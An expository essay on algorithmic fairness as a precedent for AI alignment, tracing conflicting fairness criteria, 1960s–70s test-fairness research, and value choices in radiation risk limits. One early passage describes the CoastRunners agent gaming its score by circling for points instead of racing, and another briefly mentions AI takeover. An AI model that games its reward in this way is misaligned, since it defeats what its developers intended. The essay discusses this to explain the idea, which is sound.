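# Algorithmic Fairness as a Precedent: When Technical Problems Turn Out to Contain Value Choices

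## How a technical problem can contain a choice of values

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated predictions and decisions treat groups of people justly. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, reoffend, fall ill or do well in a job. Researchers at first looked for a single mathematical condition that would make such a tool fair, and they proposed many. Proofs published from 2016 onward showed that several of the most reasonable conditions conflict, and much of the field concluded that choosing among them is a moral and political decision.

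AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Some researchers regard the history of algorithmic fairness as a precedent for it. They expect that questions engineers now treat as technical will also turn out to contain value choices. Others think the most important alignment problems have a goal nearly everyone shares, and that the difficulty is reaching it. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary and an account of how a technical problem can contain a value choice.

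### Errors and disagreements

The question "How many cars use this street each day?" has a correct answer, and a more careful count will come closer to it. The question "Does this street have too much traffic?" is value-laden, meaning that its answer depends partly on a judgement of what is good, fair or acceptable. Residents with the same figures for cars, noise and accidents can still answer it differently, because one cares about quiet and another about a quick drive to work. The counts still bear on the answer, and a resident who believes that fifty cars pass each day when five thousand do is mistaken.

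Engineers meet the same difference when a system goes wrong. The target is whatever people really want the system to predict or bring about. If everyone concerned shares the target, a shortfall is an error, and better work reduces it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes an AI agent that developers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent drove in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. The score was a bad stand-in for winning, and because nobody defended the agent's behaviour as a way of racing, the remedy was technical.

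Gabriel and Ghazavi also discuss the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people to judge the moral trade-offs facing self-driving cars. Most participants preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, but answers varied across cultures, and people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status individuals. A manufacturer could build a car that followed any one of these patterns perfectly, and some people would still object to the pattern. Making the car more accurate would not resolve their objection, because they disagree about what the car should do.

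One way to tell a factual error from a disagreement about values is to imagine that everyone involved had complete and accurate information about what each design would do. If they would then agree, their dispute was about facts. This test is hard to carry out because real disputes usually mix facts and values, and people who seem to differ in their values sometimes differ only in what accidents they expect.

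### Where the choice gets in

Value choices are seldom obvious because they tend to be part of ordinary decisions an engineer has to make before a project can go ahead, such as what criterion a system must meet, what label it learns from, how to set a parameter, or how to define a word.

Choosing the criterion for a technical problem can involve a choice of values. Suppose a town has money for one fire station. Ninety households live close together in the centre, and ten live in a village twenty minutes away along a single road. From a station in the centre, the average travel time is about two minutes, but the village is twenty minutes away. A station halfway along the road reaches everybody in ten. A planner who wants the shortest average journey builds in the centre, and one who wants to shorten the longest journey builds halfway. Both planners have correctly solved a well-defined mathematical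 problem, but choosing between the problems requires deciding how much extra delay the households in the centre should accept so that help reaches the village sooner.

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, each labeled with the answer the system should learn to give. Often developers can't measure the target directly, so they train the system on a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt, because checking under every surface costs too much. If the household just wants clean floors, the proxy introduces an error. But suppose one person in the household has asthma and worries about the dust under the bed, while another wants the sitting room to look tidy for guests. Visible dirt is then a good label for the host but a poor one for the person with asthma, so choosing it also means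 choosing whose idea of "clean" the robot will serve.

A parameter is a number that somebody has to set, such as the sensitivity of a smoke alarm. The maker can measure how many real fires the alarm catches at each level of sensitivity and how often burnt toast sets it off. Those are engineering facts, but choosing a level also depends on how bad a missed fire is compared with a false alarm in the middle of the night. Facts matter to that choice too, because people take the battery out of an alarm that annoys them.

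Value choices are hardest to notice in definitions. Official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have recently looked for it. A person who wants a job but gave up searching last year is not counted. Statisticians could measure a wider group that includes such people just as carefully. Voters hold governments responsible for the unemployment rate, so the choice of definition matters politically in a way that the survey's margin of error does not reflect.

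### Measures of fairness

We can define the basic measures with an invented example. A library uses a tool to predict which borrowers will return their books late, and it asks everyone the tool flags for a deposit. The library serves 100 students and 100 retired people.

| | Students | Retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, returned late | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, returned on time | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, returned late | 20 | 8 |
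| Not flagged, returned on time | 40 | 76 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the tool predicts. Fifty of the 100 students returned books late, so their base rate is 50%. The retired borrowers' base rate is 20%.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags. The tool flagged 10 of the 50 punctual students, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 punctual retired people, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag. The tool missed 20 of the 50 late students and 8 of the 20 late retired people, which is 40% in both groups.

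A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that a score or decision rule must meet to count as fair. The library's tool meets the criterion of equal false negative rates but not that of equal false positive rates. It also meets *predictive parity*, which requires that flagged people in each group turn out to have the outcome equally often. Of the people it flagged, 30 of 40 students and 12 of 16 retired people were late, which is 75% in each group. The tool does not meet *equal selection rates*, often called statistical parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group. It flagged 40% of students and 16% of retired people.

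A score is *calibrated* if, among people who receive a score of v, a fraction v have the outcome. If the tool had printed 0.75 beside every flagged borrower, that score would have been calibrated in both groups. Suppose it also printed 0.2 beside everyone else. Of the 144 unflagged borrowers, 28 were late, about 19%, so the score would look right for the library as a whole. But it would be too low for the unflagged students, a third of whom were late, and too high for the unflagged retired people, fewer than a tenth of whom were late.

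The librarian can defend the tool as fair because a flag means the same thing whoever receives it. A punctual student can object that she faced four times the risk of a needless deposit that a punctual retired person did. Both have their arithmetic right. After choosing one criterion, somebody still has to decide how to measure the distance from it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can have an effect, as it does here. The gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in false positive rates when measured by subtraction (24 percentage points against 15), but smaller when measured by division (2.5 to 1 against 4 to 1).

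Technical researchers have not always treated such decisions as important. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) reviewed 310 articles and listed their recurring assumptions. It found that most technical papers chose among fairness criteria as if they were interchangeable, and many assumed that a formula could fully express an ethical or legal idea. The papers also concentrated on how benefits and burdens are distributed across groups and neglected how institutions treat individuals. The library's table, for example, doesn't show whether a flagged borrower gets an explanation or a chance to object.

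### What AI alignment covers

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment does not specify whose values count, how close a match is close enough, or by what standard to judge. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that writers on alignment often leave "values" undefined, and the survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers rarely give theoretical grounds for their design choices.

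Some of the confusion comes from how the meaning of "AI alignment" has widened. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase to work around 2016 on the danger that very capable future systems might seize control from people. As other researchers took it up, it came to cover two further aims: that a system should reliably do the task its user or developer sets, and that it should not worsen harmful trends in society. A system can meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, a recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers wished may still feed addiction or political polarisation. Defining "alignment" therefore also involves a choice of values.

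In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to, and a normative part, which values to encode. He then considers the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part first and add whatever values society prefers later. Much of the fairness literature that Dolata and colleagues reviewed shows a similar attitude, including a proposal for a single framework that could enforce any definition of fairness.

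Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because methods may favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Utilitarianism similarly tells people to produce the greatest total happiness, so a reward-maximising system should be comparatively easy to fit to it. Rights are harder to fit, because a right forbids doing certain things to a person even when doing so would raise the total, and a system built to maximise a total has no natural place for such a limit. Gabriel says it "remains to be seen" how hard these limits are to build in, and he mentions designs that accept any of a top tier of good outcomes instead of seeking the single best. He concludes only that developers have to aim for openness to many values and cannot assume it.

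Gabriel's other argument does not depend on any particular training method, which makes it stronger. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing values by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers values from what people do. Gabriel replies that selecting the data still involves a choice of values, because somebody must decide whose conduct the system should study and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. His argument rests on the philosophical distinction between facts and values. Even a perfect record of what people do and believe would not establish that they are right. He therefore recommends looking for a fair process by which people with different moral beliefs could settle on principles for AI, rather than searching for the one true moral theory.

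### Fairness as a precedent

Gabriel and Ghazavi treat unfairness as a kind of misalignment. A tool that gives racially biased recommendations fails to do what society wants of it, and they call this "social value misalignment". They observe that alignment researchers have mostly imagined one person instructing one machine, and so have paid less attention to how a system should serve many people who disagree. Fairness researchers already work on that question, which creates, they write, "a significant opportunity for feedback and mutual learning". Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, had also drawn on fairness research to argue that evaluators should assess whole systems of people and machines rather than single programs.

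Dolata and colleagues write that algorithmic fairness is "just a precursor to a larger debate on value alignment". They argue that the best technical methods could not guarantee fair outcomes at scale, and that similar problems will arise when algorithms affect other human values. This forecast rests on a single case and holds only to the extent that those other values are, like fairness, open to dispute. LaCroix goes further, arguing that technical design alone cannot solve alignment and that institutions must manage it as a continuing matter of governance. But he also describes a kind of failure that involves no clash of values, in which a system has exactly the right objective and still goes wrong because the people responsible for it cannot observe or check its behaviour.

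Jha and colleagues state the opposing view most directly: "Almost no one wishes for an AI takeover." On this view, researchers who give that danger a low priority must find it implausible, so the disagreement is about facts, not values. If that is right, the alignment problem that first gave the field its name has a goal nearly everyone shares, and the dispute over fairness criteria is a poor model for it.

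## 1966 to 1976: the search for a fair test in education and hiring

Researchers began looking for a mathematical definition of fairness decades before machine learning took up the question, prompted by the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act barred universities and other bodies that received federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, and barred employers above a certain size from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. Universities and employers often used standardised tests to choose among applicants. Black applicants scored lower on average than white applicants on these tests, and critics asked whether using them was itself discrimination. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed and compares it with later work in machine learning.

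The courts gave researchers little guidance on what made a test fair. Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job at Motorola, took a five-minute screening test. In 1964 an Illinois state examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against him, because the test made no allowance for the unequal circumstances in which people grow up. On appeal, the Illinois Supreme Court found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

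In 1966, the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. He regarded discrimination as mainly an ethical matter but thought that technical competence had to come first. He also saw a difficulty with his definition. An employer can observe who succeeds after being hired, but nobody can observe an applicant's probability of success, so it has to be estimated with a statistical model.

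### Cleary's regression criterion

T. Anne Cleary turned the idea into something a college could check. She was a researcher at Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT college-admission test. A college can plot students' test scores against the grades they later earned and fit a *regression line*, the straight line that best predicts grades from scores. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if predictions from a shared line are consistently too high or too low for its members. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone who scores 500. If Black students with that score average 2.8, the prediction is too low for them, and a college that relies on it will reject people who would have done better than some of those it admits.

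Cleary looked for this effect at three racially integrated colleges. Several others had too few Black students to study. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at one of them two people independently classified students from their identification photographs, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. The researchers checked the result against a list from the NAACP. At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, in the south-west, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so the bias there favoured them.

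Cleary warned that three colleges were too few to support a general conclusion. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, made a similar comparison at thirteen institutions, with particular attention to whether prediction methods that suited white students would underrate Black students. In 1973, Nancy Cole reported in *Bias in Selection* that such underprediction was very rare in the published studies. Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

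The SAT therefore did well by Cleary's definition. But that definition treats grades as the truth, when they are only a proxy label for what a student has achieved. If professors marked Black students too harshly, a fair test would appear to overpredict their performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise this possibility, suggesting that the SAT may be biased, but less so than grades. Some researchers gave the same problem as a reason to abandon outside measures. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, for example, cites the difficulty of constructing an unbiased measure of success as grounds for studying the test's own questions instead.

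### Counting the applicants a test rejects

Other researchers accepted the grades but objected to what Cleary's criterion allowed. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, an institution should select from the two groups at rates in a ratio of five to eight. He said this would always conflict with treating individuals alike according to their predicted performance.

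Cole proposed her own criterion, which she called the equal opportunity model. She argued that applicants who would succeed if given a place deserve the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. In the terms of the library example, that means equal false negative rates across groups, where a false negative is a capable applicant whom the institution rejects.

To compare the rules, Cole imagined 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one case, a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's criterion. But minority applicants score lower on average, and about 31% of them would succeed if admitted, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The rules give these results.

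| Selection rule | Minority applicants admitted | Majority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Places in proportion to likely successes (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Every rule uses the same test, the same applicants and the same information about how scores relate to success, yet the number of minority students admitted more than triples from the top row to the bottom.

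Cole thought the most common rule, selecting applicants with the highest predicted performance, served institutions at the expense of applicants. When a test predicts poorly for some group, its members' predicted scores bunch around the group's average, and few of them reach the cutoff. They lose places because the institution has a bad test. Cole's rule requires the institution to make up for this by admitting more people from that group. In one of her cases, the usual rule admitted no minority applicants, although about 16% of them would have succeeded. Her rule lowered the share of admitted students who succeeded from 81% to 75%. She considered that drop acceptable, especially for public universities and government employers, because she thought it hard to place their claim to successful recruits above an applicant's right to an equal chance.

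Robert Linn, also in 1973, described the criterion now called predictive parity. He set it out as one possibility and did not recommend it.

### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 why such proposals would keep conflicting. He restated several definitions of fairness in terms of correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Let *a* be the correlation between group membership and the outcome, such as college grades, and *b* the correlation between test scores and the outcome. Each definition then determines how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership.

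Cleary's view was that group membership should add nothing to the prediction once the college knows the score. The link between group and outcome must then run entirely through the score, so *a* equals the group–test correlation multiplied by *b*, which makes that correlation *a*/*b*. Reversing the roles of score and outcome gives another criterion, that people with the same outcome should have the same average score whatever their group. The link between group and score must then run entirely through the outcome, so the group–test correlation is *a* × *b*. Thorndike's criterion requires, in effect, that group membership correlate equally with the test and the outcome. Darlington also briefly listed the requirement that scores have no correlation with group.

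The table gives the correlation that each criterion requires when *a* is 0.2.

| Criterion | Formula | Weak test (*b* = 0.5) | Better test (*b* = 0.8) | Perfect test (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | *a*/*b* | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's | *a* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal scores for equal outcomes | *a* × *b* | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| No correlation with group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the weak test, no single set of scores can meet more than one of these criteria. A better test brings Cleary's, Thorndike's and the equal-scores criterion closer together. A perfect test would make these three agree, but no test predicts college grades perfectly, and even a perfect one would fail the demand for no correlation with group. All four criteria agree only if *a* is zero, meaning that group and outcome are unrelated.

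The table also shows that Cleary's criterion has an odd feature. The worse a test predicts the outcome, the more strongly the criterion allows it to correlate with group membership. If *b* fell to 0.1, the formula would call for a correlation of 2, which is impossible, so no test that weak could qualify. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the correlations match Cleary's definition exactly only when the scores and outcomes follow a multivariate normal distribution, a particular bell-shaped pattern.

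Thorndike's value lies between the other two non-zero values. Darlington considered whether it might serve as a compromise but doubted it, remarking that psychometricians, who design and study mental tests, "are not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise."

He suggested asking which test was "culturally optimal" instead of which was "culturally fair". An institution would first decide how much predicted performance it was willing to give up to admit more people from a particular group. If it chose half a grade point, it would treat a minority applicant with a predicted average of 2.5 as equal to a majority applicant with 3.0. Statisticians could then find the best test for that setting. In Cole's case of 500 applicants, the institution would admit 20% of each group with a setting of half a unit, but it could not determine from data whether that setting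 was right. Cole objected that the method fixed a preference for one group in advance and could lose sight of whether the people selected would succeed.

### Values in the models

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fair selection. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick opened it with a long review of the existing models, in which they pointed out that each criterion has a converse. Cole's rule protects people who would succeed. Applying the same reasoning to people who would fail means also requiring equal false positive rates. The library's tool meets Cole's rule but fails this converse.

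Petersen and Novick believed that a selection rule could meet a criterion and its converse together only in unusual circumstances. They also mistakenly claimed, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, that equal error rates of both kinds are possible only if the groups have equal base rates. They argued that models built on group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct, and preferred to treat selection as maximising expected utility. An institution would assign a value to each possible result, such as admitting a student who succeeds or rejecting one who would have succeeded, and choose the rule with the highest average value. Those values could reflect the benefit to society of reducing disadvantage. This method is consistent, but somebody has to supply the values before it produces an answer.

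Several of the people who had devised the criteria for fair test use openly said that these criteria depended on values. Cole wrote in 1973 that each definition of bias rested on different values, and she argued for her own partly on moral grounds. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's value system is "deeply involved" in any judgement of fair test use. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers should deal with them explicitly.

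Hunter and Schmidt (1976), in *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions*, identified three mutually incompatible ethical positions on the use of tests and connected five statistical definitions of bias to them. The positions draw on individualism, which means judging applicants one at a time, and on proportional representation, which concerns the shares that groups receive. Someone who holds one position will reject a criterion that expresses another, even if the statistics are sound.

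Hunter and Schmidt argued that the dispute was partly ethical, but that any attempt to define fair use without "substantive and causal analysis" would fail. A gap in scores might come from a badly written test, poor schools or biased grading, and a university that knew which would have better reasons for choosing a remedy. The two conclusions are compatible, since people need both to know what causes a disparity and to decide who should bear the burden of it.

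### Why the research stopped

Research into mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after the 1976 issue. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing definitions, which gave little guidance on when to prefer one over another, and to a growing distance from the needs of politics and the law. This is their interpretation of the published research, and it fits what the field did next. Psychometricians turned to individual questions, asking whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer a question correctly. That is easier to study, and test developers still do it. But they usually estimate ability from the total score on the same test, so the method cannot detect a bias that affects every question alike.

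Meanwhile, institutions had to choose a rule. In 1981 the US Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, began ranking applicants on an aptitude test only against others of their own racial or ethnic group. If it referred the top tenth of each ranking, every group would have the same referral rate. The agency adopted the practice without public debate, and Congress outlawed it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Federal guidelines also adopted a rough threshold for comparing hiring rates, the four-fifths rule.

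Cleary's approach remained the default among testing experts. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) that most of them preferred it, and Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, found it still widely accepted among psychologists. This did not settle the dispute. Camilli also quotes the profession's 1999 standards, which acknowledge that fairness has different definitions "in different social and political circumstances". Cole thought that, of the competing criteria, Cleary's best suited the interests of the selecting institutions.

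Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that the research had found no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair, and "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". The profession's idea of fairness also often differed from the public's, because many people worried most about institutions misusing test scores, and psychometricians had seldom acted against such misuse.

Machine-learning researchers largely overlooked this work. Cole's rule returned in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity", and from that year new proofs established conflicts much like the one Darlington had found. Forty years after the 1976 issue, another field was learning that its formulas expressed different values. The repetition suggests that the conflict comes from the problem itself rather than from one generation's methods. It is weaker evidence about other technical problems, because both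 fields were studying how to choose among people using an imperfect score when their groups have different base rates.

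## 1972 onward: separating science from policy in setting risk limits

The psychometricians who argued about fair tests could measure most of what they needed, but their criteria still conflicted. In the same years, by contrast, regulators of radiation and toxic chemicals had to set limits on doses so small that nobody could measure the harm, so somebody had to decide what to assume in the meantime. Scientists, officials and philosophers have argued since the early 1970s over whether that decision belongs to science or to policy. The argument became pressing again in 2025, when President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model behind its radiation rules.

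### Trans-science

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the US nuclear research centre Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that scientists cannot answer. He called them trans-scientific. Because of such questions, he thought it too simple to assume, as people often do, that scientists establish the facts and politicians then decide what to do about them.

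Weinberg's main example concerned mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about this size for the public. Detecting the increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60% confidence. He also considered raising the dose about thirtyfold, to match what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. That experiment would take about 10 million mice, and researchers would then have to judge how far the result applied to people. Even an enormous experiment that found no effect could not prove the dose harmless, because the effect might be too small for it to detect.

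Very unlikely accidents raise a similar problem, which AI developers also face when they set risk thresholds for their most capable systems. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing a tree of possible failures and combining the known failure rates of the parts. The estimate might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor can fail. Nobody can check the estimate directly either, because at that rate 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would be expected to have only one accident.

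Part of the accident problem is ordinary science. Experts agree that a boiling-water reactor without further protection would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as its turbine tripped. They disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail at once.

Weinberg also applied his term to predicting how a particular person will behave and to deciding which research is most worth doing, which he recognised involves moral and aesthetic judgement. A letter to the journal that published him, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, welcomed the concept but objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, because by Weinberg's own account enough time and money could in theory settle the mouse question, but no such experiment could establish which research is most valuable. A regulator who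 makes an assumption because testing enough mice is impractical may be able to drop it later, if biologists find a cheaper way to learn the same thing.

Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in these debates was to make clear where the science ends, but he found scientists reluctant to do this. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor the nuclear scientists who opposed them fully admitted that science could not resolve the question. He recommended hearings in which opposing experts could cross-examine each other, and ordinary politics for disputes about values.

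He also saw that engineers can sometimes narrow a dispute without settling it. New reactors emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original rules allowed, so regulators could lower the limits to a level that worried fewer experts. Similarly, under Darlington's formulas, several criteria of test fairness move closer together as the test improves.

In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg contrasted the smog of Los Angeles, whose cause scientists could identify, with the question of how much cancer a tenth of natural background radiation causes. The law expects regulators to act on both, so they cannot always wait for scientists to provide an answer.

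### Two models and 100,000 people

Under the *linear no-threshold model*, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. Under a *threshold model*, doses below some level add no risk. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations many governments follow, published a cancer risk coefficient of 5.5% per sievert. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the coefficient weights cancers by severity.

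Suppose that 100,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, about the dose from some medical scans. The linear model predicts

100,000 people × 0.01 sieverts × 0.055 per sievert = 55 cancers.

A model with a threshold at 100 millisieverts predicts none.

Counting cancer deaths in this group would not show which model is right. A 2005 US National Research Council review of low-dose radiation estimated that about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. At that rate, about 20,000 of the 100,000 people would die of these cancers anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 126. An extra 55 deaths would be too few to distinguish from that variation.

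Studying more people makes the extra cancers easier to detect, but only slowly, because the number of extra cancers grows in proportion to the number of people while the chance variation grows with its square root. A dose ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many people to study. Mossman (2012), in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection*, gives this rule and the population sizes for the two smaller doses below. The last row extends the rule.

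| Dose per person | Cancers per 100,000 people, linear model | Cancers per 100,000 people, threshold model | People needed to detect the linear model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisievert | 5.5 | 0 | 1 billion |
| 10 millisieverts | 55 | 0 | 10 million |
| 100 millisieverts | 550 | 0 | 100,000 |

The main human evidence on radiation risk comes from a study of about 85,000 survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. More than 85% of them received less than 200 millisieverts, and the extra cancers in this group are within random error. Mossman warns against reading this as evidence of a safe threshold dose, because the risk may be zero or too small to measure.

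Cell studies don't settle the question either. Cells repair some radiation damage, so scientists usually assume that each unit of dose does less harm at low doses. The ICRP's coefficient already halves the risk of solid cancers for this reason, and without that adjustment the prediction of 55 would nearly double. The size of the adjustment is a matter of scientific judgement.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, US agencies were struggling to defend their decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances. Congress provided for a study of how they assessed risks. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. It distinguishes risk assessment, which is estimating how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. Managers weigh health against cost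 and other effects, which requires value judgements. The study committee warned that an agency would lose credibility if economic or political concerns seemed to influence its reading of the science.

The committee did not want to move the assessors into a separate organisation because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which no reorganisation would fix.

When data are missing, assessors have to make assumptions to estimate a risk. The committee called the plausible assumptions *inference options*. The linear model is one. Assessors also need an assumption when a chemical causes tumours in rats and they have to convert the rat's dose into a human one. They can plausibly scale by body weight or by body surface area. For a 350-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, scaling by surface area implies that the person is almost six times as sensitive per kilogram. For years the Food and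 Drug Administration scaled by body weight and the Environmental Protection Agency by surface area, so they could derive very different risks from the same rat data without either making a mistake.

The National Academies committee accepted that science alone does not determine which option to use. It wrote that the choice also involves "risk assessment policy", and recommended written guidelines covering chemicals in general. The committee explained that assessors without guidelines may fall into using the same assumptions every time, but outsiders cannot know what they are. Guidelines make the assumptions public and make it harder for an agency to choose one because of the answer it gives for a particular chemical.

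The Red Book therefore keeps managers out of individual assessments but allows a general policy to guide the work. Later writers have sometimes remembered only the separation. Mossman describes risk assessment as "purely scientific and technical", says that preferences and values belong in risk management, and cites the Red Book for support. Yet he holds that several models of low-dose risk are scientifically defensible, and an assessor who must produce one number has to choose one of these models. He proposes debating the linear model as a policy question, on economic and social grounds. This is reasonable, but it implies that a crucial step in the assessment was never purely scientific.

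### Inductive risk

Philosophers had already asked whether any scientist can avoid such choices. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

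Suppose that new shielding would spare the 100,000 people in the example above their 10 millisieverts and would cost $50 million. It prevents 55 cancers if the linear model is right and none if the threshold model is right. If *p* is the probability that the linear model is right, the shielding prevents 55 × *p* cancers on average. An official willing to spend $5 million to prevent one cancer should buy it if *p* is above 18%, while one willing to spend $1 million should buy it only if *p* is above 91%. Even if they agree that *p* is 50%, they will disagree about whether to act as though the linear model were true.

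The same arithmetic suggests a way to keep values out of science. Defenders of the *value-free ideal* hold that moral and political values should play no part in weighing evidence. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report *p* and leave the decision to the officials. Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can also hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains, for instance by giving a wide range instead of a single figure.

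Rudner had anticipated the proposal about probabilities. He thought that a scientist who reports that *p* is 50% has accepted the hypothesis that *p* is 50%, and so must have judged the evidence for it to be sufficient. This argument is not decisive, because a person can be half-confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence.

Heather Douglas made a more practical case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling a borderline growth cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling it harmless could leave people unprotected. The data used to calculate *p* already reflect many such decisions. A scientist could in theory report the result under every possible reading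 of every slide, but an official could do little with such a report.

In a 2009 book, Douglas held that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never count as evidence, so her argument does not let scientists believe whatever suits them. The argument matters less as evidence accumulates, because a few borderline slides will not change the conclusion when thousands of clear cases point the same way.

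### Missing evidence and conflicting criteria

The linear and threshold models make incompatible claims about radiation risk, and good enough evidence would show which is closer to the truth. Officials had to make a value choice because they had to act before the evidence was complete. Test fairness differs in that the criteria do not describe the world, so an institution would have to choose among them even if it knew Darlington's correlations exactly.

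Better evidence would remove that choice, but people who all accepted the linear model could still disagree about how much to spend to prevent 55 cancers. Regulators who share the model have set different limits. In 1991 the NRC capped a worker's dose at 50 millisieverts a year, aiming to make the risk of death from radiation roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. At about the same time, the ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, which the NRC declined to adopt.

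### The 2025 order and the linear model

The NRC adopted the linear model in 1991 "as a policy matter", because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. Besides obeying fixed dose limits, facilities had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle called ALARA. If every dose carries some risk, as the linear model assumes, there is reason to reduce even legal doses. Petitioners later argued that low doses of radiation are good for people and asked the NRC to abandon the model, but it denied their three petitions in 2021. It also defended ALARA, explaining that the rule required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

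On 23 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It directs the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses that would be enough on their own to protect people. The American Institute of Physics reported that the order criticised the existing approach for lacking a "sound scientific basis".

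In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which keeps the linear model on the grounds that no alternative has enough scientific support to regulate by. The NRC also rejected determinate limits for cancer because scientists have not established a threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 millisieverts. That is a fifth of a worker's yearly limit and a tenth of the threshold assumed in the example of 100,000 people.

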